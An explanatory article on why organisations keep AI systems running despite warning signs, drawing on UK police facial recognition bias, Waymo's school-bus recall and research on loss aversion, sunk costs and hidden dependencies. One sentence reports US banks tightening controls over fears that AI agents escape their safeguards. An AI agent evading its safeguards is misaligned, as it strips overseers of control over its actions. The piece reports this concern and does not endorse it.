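# Why deployed AI systems are hard to switch off when nothing has visibly gone wrong

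## What withdrawing an AI system involves

Withdrawing an AI system means ending the use of a system already in service. The decision may fall to the developer (the organisation that builds a model and decides whether to offer it), the deployer (an organisation that uses the system in its own work or services), or a regulator or court. Organisations and governments often keep systems running after good reasons to stop have appeared, especially when no accident has forced them to reconsider. Proposed explanations include decision-makers' psychology, hidden dependencies (people, processes or other systems that rely on the system without any record of it), and blame and organised interests. Sceptics reply that organisations end things more often than people suppose.

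In September 2024, British police chiefs learned that their face-matching system was more likely to suggest wrong matches for images of women, Black people and people aged 40 and under, according to Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. Detectives use the system to compare a picture of an unknown suspect, such as a security camera image, with about 19 million custody photographs on the Police National Database. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) reports that forces run around 25,000 of these searches a month, using an algorithm that the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, procured from the company Cognitec. The National Physical Laboratory, a measurement institute, had tested the algorithm at the ministry's request.

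The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher confidence threshold so that the software would return only closer matches. This greatly reduced the bias, but it also cut the share of searches that produced any potential match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were losing investigative leads, and the order was reversed the following month. As of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, though nobody knew how many people officers had questioned after a false match.

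The police had reasons to keep using the system. The Home Office says the algorithm finds the right person in over 99% of searches when that person is in the database, and a trained operator and an investigating officer must both check each match by eye. The ministry had also bought a replacement that can run without significant differences between groups. But the old system's false positive rates differed widely, and Wilding and Booth, in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary*, report rates at certain settings of 5.5% for Black faces, 4.0% for Asian faces and 0.04% for white faces. They also quote police and crime commissioners, the elected officials who oversee forces, describing the lack of evidence that anyone had suffered as "more by luck than design".

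In January 2026 police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer in Southampton, for a burglary in a city he had never visited, and held him for nearly ten hours. Thames Valley Police admitted to him that bias in the software may have played a part, but denied that the arrest was unlawful, saying it was based on officers' own visual assessment. Police inspectors reported in November 2026, over two years after the chiefs first heard of the bias, that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises a Guardian article.

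### Pause, return, retirement and recall

Raising the threshold was a repair, because the system stayed in service with a different setting. Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024) similarly separate repair from abandonment in *The Fall of an Algorithm*, a study of 40 campaigns against algorithms that critics thought harmful. They note that many owners try repair first. Their "abandonment" is broader than withdrawal because it includes systems that never entered service.

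The mildest kind of withdrawal is a pause, which stops use while somebody investigates or fixes a problem. Essex Police paused its live facial recognition, in which cameras scan passers-by in real time, after a Cambridge study raised concerns about accuracy and bias. Essex Police's *LFR understanding the results* (2026) reports that a second study, by the National Physical Laboratory, reached the force three months later and found no statistically significant bias at the three settings it tested. By March 2026 the force was ready to resume, with revised policies and updated software, according to *BBC* (2026), the campaign group Big Brother Watch's note on a news report. A pause is probably the easiest kind of withdrawal to order because it commits nobody to a final verdict.

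Returning to an earlier version keeps the service running, but it helps only if that version still exists and is safer. It would not have helped with the police database, because Wilding and Boffey describe the versions before a 2021 update as less accurate, with similar bias.

Retirement ends the use of a system for good, with or without a successor. Oregon's Department of Human Services retired a tool for screening child welfare calls. Two weeks after an Associated Press story about the tool, the department decided to halt the pilot, which had run for four years.

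A recall applies to AI systems that other people already have. *Article 3* of the EU's AI Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines it as any measure aimed at returning a system to its provider, taking it out of service or disabling its use. The Act uses "withdrawal" more narrowly, to mean stopping a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. In ordinary usage, "withdrawal" covers all four measures.

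American vehicle regulators use "recall" more loosely, which can mislead. In December 2025 the robotaxi company Waymo announced a recall after its cars had repeatedly driven past stopped school buses in Austin, Texas. The recall was a software update to 3,067 vehicles, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US transport accident investigator. The cars stayed on the road. ABC7 News' *Waymo issues voluntary recall after recorded issues in Texas* (2025) noted that nobody had reported an injury.

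Austin's school district had asked Waymo to stop operating during the hours when children board and leave buses. WSMV's *Self-driving Waymo vehicles repeatedly passed stopped school buses, officials say* (2025) quotes the district's police chief as saying that Waymo "respectfully declined to stop operating". Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports the company's reason, which was that an update on 17 November had already made its cars better than human drivers in these situations. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car stopped for a bus that was loading pupils and sent a remote assistant a query about whether the bus had its signals on. The assistant answered no, and the car drove past. There was no crash, and five other vehicles passed the same bus, so the episode does not settle whether Waymo's comparison with human drivers was wrong, but it shows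 that the recall had not ended the behaviour that prompted it.

### Who can order a withdrawal

A deployer can pause or retire its use of any system, and can go back to an earlier version if it still has access to one. A developer can often do the same for all its customers at once, and is usually the one that has to carry out a recall. People outside both organisations can mostly only ask them to act, as the Austin school district did. Of the 40 systems that Johnson and colleagues examined, 24 had been ended in at least one place where they were used, mostly by the choice of an organisation that built or used them. Such choices may have little to do with danger. *To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) sorts the reasons for stopping into six groups, only one of which is ethical concerns; others include cost, technical trouble and a change of priorities.

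Regulators and courts can force an unwilling owner to withdraw a system. The US Federal Trade Commission banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years. A Dutch court made the government stop using an algorithm that had wrongly flagged thousands of low-income residents for benefits fraud, and courts in Arkansas and Idaho ruled against algorithms that allocated care under Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes. Legislatures and city councils can also ban a use. But Johnson and colleagues found that withdrawals enforced by courts or agencies always took significantly longer than voluntary ones, often several years. The lawyers in Idaho spent 2,000 hours on their case.

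An authority also has to know that there is something to stop. The Home Office had the first test findings on the police algorithm in March 2024, and its ministers learned of the bias that October, according to *Police* (2026), a Home Office minister's written answer to Parliament. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, learned of the bias only in the week before it published its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), in which it called this disappointing.

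Under the EU's AI Act, deployers of "high-risk" systems (a legal category for sensitive uses and safety-critical products) must suspend use if they have reason to think it may present a risk, even if no one has been injured. The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires them to tell the provider and the national authority. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* lists the start dates for this duty as 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for products. For general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, the European Commission's *Article 93* allows the Commission to request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

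How much such a request can achieve depends on where the model runs. A hosted model runs on its provider's computers and customers use it over the internet, so the provider can cut off every user at once or replace the version they receive, whether or not they are ready. An open-weight model is one whose files the developer has published for anyone to download and run on their own machines. The developer can stop distributing new copies but cannot disable those already downloaded, so a recall in the AI Act's sense can achieve little. Each deployer decides separately whether to withdraw the model, and the developer and the authorities may not know who some of the deployers are. This arrangement can appeal to deployers because nobody else can take the model away or change it overnight.

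### Being able to stop and deciding to stop

Whether anyone can stop an AI system is a technical question, and for some systems it is becoming a serious one. Some US banks are tightening controls on their AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, because they fear the agents will escape their safeguards, according to Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026). The British police, however, were able to change the threshold and reverse the change within about a month, and Waymo could have kept its cars away from school buses at certain hours. Both had the means to stop or at least limit their systems, so we need to explain how they decided whether to use them.

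A simple sum, the withdrawal comparison, states what a sound decision would have to weigh. Let p be the chance in any one year that the system causes serious harm and H the size of that harm in money. Let W be the one-off cost of removing the system, and B the yearly benefit it brings over the best alternative. Looking T years ahead, withdrawal is the better choice if

p × H × T > W + B × T

The left side is the expected harm that withdrawal avoids, and the right side is the cost of removal plus the benefits lost. If p is 1%, H is $2 billion, W is $30 million and B is $5 million, the expected harm is $20 million a year.

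| Years ahead (T) | Expected harm avoided | Removal cost plus lost benefits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20 million | $35 million |
| 2 | $40 million | $40 million |
| 3 | $60 million | $45 million |

Over three years, withdrawing the system works out $15 million better than keeping it. A manager who looks only one year ahead compares $20 million of expected harm from keeping it with $35 million in removal costs and lost benefits from withdrawing it, and keeps it. The figures are the same at each later yearly review, so the manager keeps it again. Three such decisions expose the organisation, or the people its system affects, to $60 million of expected harm in return for $15 million of benefits, and the $30 million removal bill is still to pay. Each decision is correct over a one-year horizon, and the harm will seldom occur. At a yearly risk of 1%, the chance of avoiding it is 97% over three years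 and about 90% over ten. The manager should therefore expect a quiet record, meaning a period of use in which nobody has reported visible harm, even if the system is as dangerous as its critics say.

Withdrawal is worthwhile only if the yearly expected harm exceeds the yearly benefit, and then only after W ÷ (p × H − B) years, which is two in the example. If p were 0.2% instead of 1%, the expected harm would be $4 million a year against a benefit of $5 million, and keeping the system would be better over any period. The result therefore depends heavily on p, which is usually the least well-known figure for a system that has not yet failed. The calculation holds the risk constant, gives later years the same weight as the present one, and leaves out who bears the harm and who receives the benefit.

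In the police case, one side of the comparison was easier to measure than the other. Within a month the forces could count the leads they had lost, but there was no comparable count of people wrongly questioned, even though forces ran more than half a million searches between 2018 and 2024. The planned replacement also mattered, because a system with only a few months left has a small T, which favours leaving it in place. That argument weakens each time the replacement date slips, and an organisation that repeats it at every delay ends up in the same position as the manager with the yearly review.

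The rival explanations for why AI systems stay in service emphasise different terms. The psychological explanation is that people overestimate B, the benefit of keeping a system, because they weigh losing that benefit more heavily than an equal gain (loss aversion). They also count money already spent (sunk costs), which should not affect the decision. A second explanation is that hidden dependencies make W, the burden of withdrawal, large, and larger than anyone's records suggest. Those who stress blame and organised interests argue that decision-makers give too little weight to p × H, the expected harm, because they will answer for the disruption of a withdrawal but get no credit for harm that never happened. Sceptics hold that organisations judge all the terms tolerably well and withdraw many systems, and that when a system stays in service, B is usually large.

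## The case that psychology keeps systems running

The psychological view is that people who decide whether to withdraw a system keep it longer than their own goals justify. They may have the right figures and want what is best for the organisation, but they give some of those figures too much weight. Psychologists have tested loss aversion and the effect of sunk costs since the 1970s, mostly on students and with imaginary money, and some of the best-known results have been hard to repeat.

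### Loss aversion

The psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1979) introduced the idea of loss aversion in *Prospect Theory*. They proposed a value function, a curve that relates the amount a person gains or loses to how good or bad it feels. People measure the amount from a reference point, often their current situation. Someone offered a $20 bet on a coin toss, for example, thinks about winning or losing $20, not about their total wealth after each outcome (Kahneman and Tversky, 1984). The curve flattens as the amounts grow, so a second $100 matters less than the first. It is also steeper for losses than for gains, and this difference is called loss aversion.

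Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, put numbers on the curve. Their median estimates give

v(x) = x^0.88 for a gain of x

v(−x) = −2.25 × x^0.88 for a loss of x

so that a gain of $100 has a value of about 58 and a loss of $100 a value of about −130. The estimates came from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, who spent three one-hour sessions choosing between gambles and sure amounts. When the students had to say what prize would make them accept an even chance of losing $100, the median answer was $202.

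In the earlier worked example, removing the system would cost $45 million in removal expenses and lost benefits but avoid $60 million of expected harm over three years. If the manager feels the $45 million as a loss and gives it a weight of 2, close to the 1992 estimate, it counts as $90 million. That is more than the $60 million gain from avoiding harm, so the manager keeps the system.

| How the manager feels the two sides | Harm avoided | Removal cost plus lost benefits | Choice |
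|---|---|---|---|
| Both at face value | 60 | 45 | Withdraw |
| Only the cost and lost benefits as a loss | 60 | 90 | Keep |
| Both as losses | 120 | 90 | Withdraw |

The last row shows that loss aversion alone does not favour keeping the system. If the manager also feels the future harm as a loss, both sides of the comparison double and the choice is the same as it would be without loss aversion. The bias appears only when the manager takes the running system as the reference point and treats the avoided harm as a gain.

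Students in a study by Tversky and Kahneman showed the same dependence on the reference point. They considered an even chance of losing $20 or winning $50, then said how large the prize would have to be for a second gamble, with a possible loss of $50, to be equally attractive. The median answer was $112, so they wanted an extra $62 of possible gain to offset an extra $30 of possible loss. The researchers then added $70 to every outcome, so that nobody could lose anything. The asymmetry disappeared, and the students wanted only $29 more in the best outcome to offset a $30 reduction in the worst.

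When a system has had no visible problems, people naturally judge any change against the service they already have. When British police forces raised the threshold on their face-matching software, the leads that disappeared were plainly a loss, but no one could see the benefit to the people who were spared questioning after a false match.

Prospect theory itself raises a difficulty here. Besides the value function, it includes decision weights, which describe how people treat probabilities, and Tversky and Kahneman found that people usually give small probabilities too much weight. A 1% chance of losing $400 amounts to a $4 loss on average, but the median student found it as bad as losing $14 for certain. In choices about unlikely losses, the students played safe 80% of the time. The manager faces the same kind of choice, between a certain loss and a 1% yearly chance of a disaster.

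If a manager feels both outcomes as losses, the 1992 estimates imply that a 1% chance of a $2 billion harm within one year feels about 1.4 times as bad as a certain loss of $35 million. Even a manager who looks only one year ahead would then withdraw the system, although the expected losses for that year favour keeping it. The estimates come from bets of a few hundred dollars, so applying them here is a very long stretch, but it is clear enough that a manager who behaved as the students did, and thought of the harm as a loss, would be too quick to withdraw.

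Tversky and Kahneman note that people may either greatly overweight a very small probability or neglect it altogether. The psychological explanation therefore seems to need neglect as well as loss aversion, so that the manager feels the loss from withdrawing the system but hardly thinks about the harm it might do. Years without an accident could easily produce that neglect, but this is a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

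The marketing scholars David Gal and Derek Rucker argued in 2018 that the evidence does not show that losses generally weigh more than gains, and that inertia can explain much of the behaviour that others attribute to loss aversion. Someone with no clear preference between two options has no reason to swap one for the other. On this view, the manager keeps the system running because they see no strong reason to switch it off, rather than because they dread losing it.

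If Gal and Rucker are right, a clear reason to withdraw a system should be enough to overcome the tendency to keep it, whereas loss aversion of the classic size would require the benefits of withdrawal to be about twice as large as the losses. In the worked example, the manager keeps the system only if the weight on losses is above 1.33 (60 divided by 45), so a weight of 2 would keep it running but a weight of 1.2 would not. An estimate from 25 graduate students choosing between gambles is weak evidence for which of these weights is closer to that of a procurement committee.

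### Preference for what is already in place

Experiments on status quo bias measure how often people stay with the existing option, whatever the cause. In *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988) gave questionnaires to 486 students, mostly in the first year of a business degree. Each question described a decision and offered two to four options. One question asked students how they would invest an inheritance. Some read that the inheritance was cash, and others that much of it was already in a particular investment. The second group also read that the tax and commission on any change would be insignificant.

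Students chose most options more often when the questionnaire presented them as the existing arrangement. Samuelson and Zeckhauser summarised the pooled answers in a simple formula. If a share N of people choose an option when nothing is in place yet, then the share who choose it as the status quo is about

0.17 + 0.83 × N

An option that half of people would choose afresh attracts about 59% when it is already in place. One that 40% would choose afresh attracts half, and one that only 10% would choose attracts about 25%. The bias can therefore decide a close call and more than double the share who choose an unpopular option, but most people in the experiment still dropped such an option.

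Another of their questions is closer to the decision to withdraw something as conditions change. Students ran a regional airline and leased aircraft for each of two years, and they could change the fleet between years at no cost. Some received a good economic forecast for the first year and a bad one for the second, and others received the reverse. When the bad forecast came first, 43% of students leased the larger fleet for that year. When it came second, 57% did, and half of that group had leased the large fleet in the good year and kept it when the outlook worsened. The groups had only 23 and 28 students, so the gap of 14 percentage points is weak evidence on its own, though it fits the general pattern.

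Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, published their plan and then repeated four of the original scenarios with two groups of just over 300 Americans each. They found strong support for the bias in three scenarios, on budgets, investments and college jobs, but no substantial support in the fourth, on the colour of a car.

Outside the laboratory, Samuelson and Zeckhauser found the bias in how Harvard employees chose health plans and how American academics divided their pension contributions between shares and bonds. Xiao and colleagues describe a clearer case from car insurance in two neighbouring states. Pennsylvania drivers had a full right to sue after an accident by default, and 75% kept it when they could have given it up for a lower premium. New Jersey drivers started with a limited right, and only 20% paid more for the full one. People in the two states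 probably didn't differ that much in how they valued the right to sue.

However, keeping what is in place can be sensible because, as Xiao and colleagues explain, switching costs money, the results of a change are uncertain, and an option that has worked before will probably work again. Some of the questions put to the students ruled out switching costs, but a hospital or a police force replacing its software has to pay them. Past performance is a weaker guide to rare harms, since even a dangerous system will usually have a record free of serious incidents. Such a record is much better evidence that the system works day to day, and a manager could easily mistake evidence of everyday reliability for evidence that rare harms are unlikely.

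Samuelson and Zeckhauser also thought the bias would be stronger in real life than in their questionnaires, where students at least had to choose an option. At work, people may not notice that there is a decision to make, so the existing arrangement continues without anyone having chosen it. This seems especially true of software, which keeps running until somebody raises the question of withdrawing it.

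### Money already spent

Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, tested whether people ignore sunk costs, as standard economics says they should. In their best experiment, the first 60 people who came to buy a season ticket at Ohio University's theatre were randomly charged the full $15, $13 or $8, and the seller described the discounts as a promotion. Arkes and Blumer dropped six buyers who had come as couples and counted how many tickets the other 54 used.

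Over the first five plays of the season, people who had paid full price used an average of 4.11 tickets, against 3.32 and 3.29 in the two discount groups. They all held tickets to the same plays, so the price they had paid should not have affected how many they used. Over the last five plays, the groups did not differ significantly. The effect therefore lasted about six months and then faded, and the first-half result was only just significant on a fairly lenient test.

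Their most quoted result is more dramatic, but it comes from a hypothetical scenario. Students read that they ran an airline company that had spent $10 million on developing a plane invisible to radar. When the project was 90% complete, a rival began selling a better and cheaper one. Of 48 students, 41 chose to spend the last tenth of the research money. Another 60 students read that the company had not started such a plane but could spend its last $1 million on one, with the rival's plane already on sale. Only 10 of them chose to spend the money.

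The two versions differ in more than the money spent. In the first, the project is also nearly complete, and people may like to finish things or think the last tenth of the work is good value. Later researchers have raised this objection to sunk-cost experiments generally. Arkes and Blumer did rule out one rival explanation, that students rejected the unstarted plane because it looked too cheap to be any good. Raising its budget to $10 million produced exactly the same answers.

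They explain the behaviour with the value function. Someone who has already lost a lot is on the flat part of the curve, where a little more loss hardly hurts and a recovery would feel very good. Stopping also makes the loss certain and amounts to admitting waste. In another version of the aeroplane question, students who had already spent the money put the chance of financial success at 41%, compared with 34% among those who had not. In *The Role of Probability of Success Estimates in the Sunk Cost Effect*, Arkes and Hutzel later told some participants the exact chance of success, which left them little room for optimism, and the effect was still there. So people can keep spending on a failing project without deceiving themselves about the odds.

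A dislike of waste is a plausible motive for keeping a system running, though the evidence for it is uneven. *Revisiting the Psychology of Waste* reports replicating two of three studies on waste that Arkes published in 1996. In one of the two replicated studies, participants rated avoiding waste as their most important reason.

The economists Preston McAfee, Hugo Mialon and Sue Mialon argued in 2010 that it can be rational to consider sunk costs, for reasons of information, reputation and limited resources. An organisation may learn something about how much work remains from what it has spent so far. A manager known for abandoning projects may find that nobody will commit to the next one. An organisation that has spent its budget on one system may be unable to afford another, so the old system is the best it can have.

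The last two reasons also apply to a ministry or company that has spent years installing an AI system and training its staff. If it drops the system at the first criticism, staff may put less effort into learning the next one. But these are disadvantages of withdrawing, and the withdrawal comparison can include them at their actual size. The amount already spent is a poor measure of them, and it doesn't help estimate p, the yearly chance of serious harm, which is usually what the new evidence concerns.

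Most sunk-cost research, like the aeroplane example, asks whether people will put more money into something unfinished. An organisation considering withdrawal already has a working system and must decide whether to keep using it, which is closer to the position of the theatre-goers with their tickets. Their behaviour suggests that the effect of the original payment weakens with time. If that holds for organisations, sunk costs should matter most in the first months after an expensive launch, and would not explain well why software is still running after ten years. Regular spending on upgrades might renew the effect, but we can't determine that from the theatre experiment.

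### Responsibility for the first decision

The psychologist Barry Staw suspected that people persist with a failing choice partly because they made it. In his 1976 experiment, business students played a financial executive who had $10 million to give to one of a company's two divisions. Some students chose the division themselves, and others read that someone else had chosen it. They then saw five years of results, in which the chosen division had done either well or badly. Finally, they divided another $20 million between the two divisions. Students who had chosen the failing division gave it more than students who had inherited the choice. Researchers call this tendency to keep investing in one's own failing choice escalation of commitment.

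Many studies followed, and Sleesman and colleagues carried out a meta-analysis in 2012. Researchers have reported escalation in personal, business, political and gambling decisions. But most of the experiments used hypothetical scenarios like Staw's, so they may share the same weaknesses.

Attempts to repeat Staw's original experiment have gone badly more often than its fame would suggest. Singer and Singer (1986) recreated the condition in which students were responsible for a choice that had failed, and found no escalation. Some participants cut the failing division's money, and others gave the two divisions similar amounts. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in a public replication record, lists two later attempts. Schultze and Schulz-Hardt's 2022 attempt had mixed results. A 2021 attempt with 365 participants, about 50% more than Staw had, failed to find the effect, as participants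 invested more in whichever division looked more promising. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), whose plan was public in advance, found partial support. Escalation probably happens, but Staw's experiment does not show it reliably, and it would be unwise to assume that every official who bought a system will defend it.

Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey (2009), in *Preference-based escalation*, offer a partial explanation for the disagreement. In their two experiments, people who had made the first choice liked it better than people who had not. Once the researchers accounted for this preference, responsibility made no further difference. Participants who had not made the choice but favoured it persisted as much as those who had made it.

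A successor will judge a system more freely if their predecessor kept it running to justify the original decision, but not if both of them believe in the system. Organisations often choose successors from among the people who worked on the project, and these people are likely to believe in it.

### Studies of organisations

The best evidence from real organisations comes from banking, where the accounts can show that a bank held on to a bad loan too long. When a borrower gets into trouble, the bank can set money aside for the expected loss and eventually write the loan off, or it can wait and hope the borrower recovers. In *Escalation at the credit window*, Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997) followed 132 California banks for nine years and found that turnover among senior managers predicted both larger provisions for losses and more write-offs of bad loans. They also tested whether bad loans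 were causing executives to lose their jobs, and found that provisions and write-offs did not predict turnover.

This fits the psychological account well. A new executive can take the bank's present condition as the reference point, so writing off old losses doesn't mean admitting a mistake of their own. But self-interest predicts the same behaviour. A newcomer who declares the losses early can blame them on the previous management and will look better in later years. The study links new executives to different decisions, but it doesn't show how much of the difference came from how the newcomers thought and how much from what they stood to lose.

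Persistence can also come from relationships. *Relationship banking and escalating commitments to bad loans* examined small Texas banks between 1994 and 2002 and found that they escalated their commitment to bad loans more in smaller counties than in larger ones, even after allowing for psychological and social influences. In a small place the banker may know the borrower and depend on the same local economy. Something similar could happen between a government department and its only supplier, although the cause would be their interests more than anyone's state of mind.

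There is less evidence on whether organisations can get the benefit without waiting for someone to leave. In *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*, Dunegan, Barton and Duchon took advice that others had drawn mainly from student experiments and tested it in a functioning organisation. They found conditional support for giving later decisions to someone other than the person who made the first, but none for reducing the risk that a failed project poses. A third remedy is to hold people accountable for how they reach a decision. According to FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*, in 2021 Schulz-Hardt and colleagues copied the original 1992 laboratory experiment on this remedy as closely as they could and did not obtain its effects.

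Experience and training do not seem to offer much protection against these biases. Arkes and Blumer found that students who had taken economics courses were just as prone to the sunk-cost effect as those who had not. In *High in Numeracy, High in Reflection, but Still Irrationally Biased*, Reyna, Roue and colleagues found that certified public accountants, who work with probabilities and expected values for a living, were also open to biases in risky choices. A manager's past mistakes may matter more. In two experiments with innovation managers, Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester found that having stuck with a failing project affected later escalation of commitment differently from having dropped a promising one. An organisation that still regrets abandoning something useful may therefore react differently to new warnings than one that regrets persisting.

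The evidence suggests that a company or ministry will somewhat favour whatever system is already running, especially when the arguments are close and nobody has scheduled a decision. It does not show how many months or years this bias adds to a system's life. The experiments concern money, jobs, aircraft and other everyday choices. They do not test what people do when the risk falls on strangers, as it does with a face-matching system or a car that passes school buses. A decision to keep a system also does not prove bias, since high removal costs or large benefits could lead to the same decision.

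The findings justify some precautions that take little effort. An organisation can ask whether it would adopt the system today, given what it now knows, which is the neutral form of the question that Samuelson and Zeckhauser used. It can describe the possible harm as a loss alongside the lost service, so that both are judged from the same reference point. It can also give the review to someone who neither chose the system nor argued for it. The bank study and the test by Dunegan and colleagues both suggest using a new decision-maker, and the work of Schulz-Hardt and colleagues suggests checking that this person does not already support the system.

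## The case that hidden dependencies make withdrawal costly

A manager who would not adopt a system today can still be right to keep it, because removing it means paying to replace everything that has come to rely on it since it was installed. People who stress hidden dependencies therefore think that most organisations with risky old systems judge their position fairly well. The cost of removal, W in the withdrawal comparison, is high, and nobody can tell how high until the work has begun.

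In the earlier example, W was $30 million and withdrawal became worthwhile after two years. If W is really $60 million, it takes four years, and a manager who looks three years ahead should keep the system. Someone who cannot tell which figure is right needs to find out who relies on the system, not overcome a bias, and often nobody has kept a record of who does.

### How dependencies form

A city council that buys a model to score housing repair requests by urgency could drop it in the first week with almost no disruption, because the clerks who used to sort the requests still work there and remember how.

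Soon the finance team notices that the scores predict spending and copies them into its forecasts, and a plumbing contractor uses them to plan shifts. Neither tells the team that runs the model. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, calls such users "undeclared consumers". People working to a deadline take whatever signal is most convenient, and without access controls the model's owners may never find out. Even an improvement can then do damage. If the council corrects a model that has been scoring every request too high, the finance team's forecast will fall although the houses need as many repairs as before.

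Engineers create other dependencies on purpose. Suppose the council also wants to rank repairs in schools, and its engineers build a small model that adjusts the housing score rather than training one from scratch. Sculley and colleagues call a chain of such models a correction cascade, and warn that it can reach a deadlock in which improving any one model makes the whole chain worse. Removing the first model disables all the others. The engineers also have to write "glue code" that feeds data into the model and carries the results elsewhere. This code might make up 95% or more of a mature system, and it tends to tie the owner to one product.

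The council then rearranges its work around the scores. It sets a target of visiting every request above 80 within a day, redraws the inspectors' rounds to meet it, and writes the target into the contractor's agreement. If the council withdraws the model, the target becomes meaningless, and somebody has to agree a new one with everyone involved. By this stage few people think about the model. In *Intensifying to cease*, Mehrizi, Modol and Nezhad (2019) draw on earlier research to explain that people pay less attention to a system's details the more they work with it.

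After a year or two the clerks have moved to other jobs, and their replacements have never sorted requests by hand. The council probably bought the model partly to save the clerks' wages, so its budget no longer covers the old posts. Finally, it stops asking tenants the questions that the clerks used to judge urgency, since the model doesn't need the answers, and it cancels the licence for the old software. Switching off the model would then leave the council with no way to sort requests until somebody built one.

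Each of these steps saved the council some money or effort, and the accounts show no cost for any of them. Some would take much longer to reverse than others. The finance team could probably find another predictor within weeks, but recruiting and training clerks might take a year.

Sculley and colleagues wrote from their own experience and did not measure how often such dependencies occur or what they cost. They also wrote about models that companies trained and ran themselves, while many deployers now rent a hosted model. The provider of a hosted model can see which accounts call it but not who has copied its answers into a spreadsheet, so hosting makes only part of the problem easier.

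Hidden connections can make a system more dangerous as well as harder to remove. Sculley and colleagues cite the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete experimental code was still in its system. An organisation that doesn't know what a system is connected to will underestimate both W and p, the yearly chance of serious harm.

Some effects of a system also last after it is removed. *AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) lists several, including risk scores that stay in people's records and categories that staff keep using as informal good practice. In the council's case, a tenant whom the model wrongly marked as a frequent complainer might keep that label for years. Frimpong's argument is mostly conceptual, and he acknowledges how little evidence there is. For example, Amazon dropped an experimental hiring tool that marked down women, but no independent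 account describes what happened to its hiring afterwards. Cleaning up the records takes work, but much of it would be necessary even if the system stayed, so W should include only the extra work that stopping creates.

### How managers weigh the cost of replacement

Surveys suggest that managers pay attention to these connections. Furneaux and Wade (2011), in *An Exploration of Organizational Level Information Systems Discontinuance Intentions*, interviewed people who decide when organisations replace their information systems, then surveyed senior decision-makers in the United States and Canada. Managers were more inclined to replace a system when it couldn't do what they needed, when support was hard to get, and when it had few technical links to other systems. The amount already invested in a system did not significantly weaken their intention to replace it, although existing theory and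 the interviews had suggested it would.

That result counts against a simple sunk-cost explanation, but the second survey complicates that conclusion. In *Impediments to Information Systems Replacement*, Furneaux and Wade (2017) used the answers of 112 senior managers to build a model in which the perceived risk of replacing a system lowers the intention to replace it. Complexity and past investment are both associated with higher perceived risk. Prevailing views about which kind of system an organisation ought to have are, in turn, associated with heavier investment.

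Past spending could therefore matter because an expensive system usually has more features and connections, so more can go wrong when it is removed. Managers who are attached to an expensive system may also describe their reluctance as a concern about risk. A survey taken at one time cannot distinguish between these explanations. Both surveys measured what managers intended to do, not what they did, and both concerned obsolete systems, which pose a different problem from systems that work well but may be dangerous. Managers can also report only the links they know about, so if hidden dependencies are common, the surveys understate how much integration should worry them.

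Mehrizi and colleagues followed four software companies that were replacing the technology behind their products. The smallest had about 40 employees and ten clients for a single product. One of the larger companies had about 900 clients, ten core products and 100 customised ones, and their components relied on one another. One chief executive envied newer competitors, who did not have to "fight with the monster we have created over the years".

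They found that companies often had to strengthen parts of the old arrangement for a while to keep it from ending too early. An organisation might have to do something similar with an AI system, for instance by paying experienced staff to stay and support software it has already decided to drop. This raises W at the start, when the benefits of withdrawal are still uncertain. A manager with a one-year budget will probably find it easier to pay for another year of ordinary maintenance.

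### Old systems in government

Governments still run many computer systems that officials want to replace. For *Information Technology* (2025), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, asked 24 agencies for the three systems they most needed to modernise. It then scored the 69 systems they named on features such as age, running cost and security. The 11 worst are about 41 years old on average. Eight of them use outdated programming languages, and seven have known security weaknesses. The Environmental Protection Agency cannot fix the weaknesses in its system without modernising it.

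The oldest of the 11 systems, at the Department of Defense, is 60 years old, and the department had no plan to modernise it. Only three agencies had a full plan for what to do with the old system once its replacement was running. An agency without such a plan can easily end up paying for both. GAO had made a similar list of ten systems in 2019, and by February 2025 agencies had finished modernising three of them.

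British figures support the claim that organisations do not know what removal would cost. The UK government defines a legacy system as one that is out of support, impossible to update, no longer cost-effective or otherwise too risky. Its *State of digital government review* (2025) estimates that legacy systems make up about 28% of central government technology. The share ranges from 10% to 60% between organisations, and from about 10% to 70% between police forces. Around 15% of the people surveyed could not estimate their share, and there is no comprehensive record of legacy systems for central government or for the public sector as a whole. An organisation that cannot list its legacy systems is unlikely to know what depends on them.

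The government gives these systems a red rating when failure is both likely and damaging. TechRadar's *One in four UK government computer systems are running on outdated technology* reports that nearly a quarter of 319 assessed systems have this rating, according to research by the think tank Re:State. The review mentions possible threats to health, personal safety and even life.

The same review weakens the claim that keeping these systems is sensible. Maintaining them often costs three to four times as much as maintaining a modern alternative. Upkeep that high lowers B, the yearly benefit over the best alternative, and could make it negative. Half of the people surveyed said that money budgeted for dealing with old systems frequently goes to something else. The Driver and Vehicle Licensing Agency, for example, had to divert money to meet changes in electric vehicle policy. Delay makes the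 eventual job larger and more expensive. This looks a lot like the behavior of the manager who compares costs one year at a time and keeps the system at every review.

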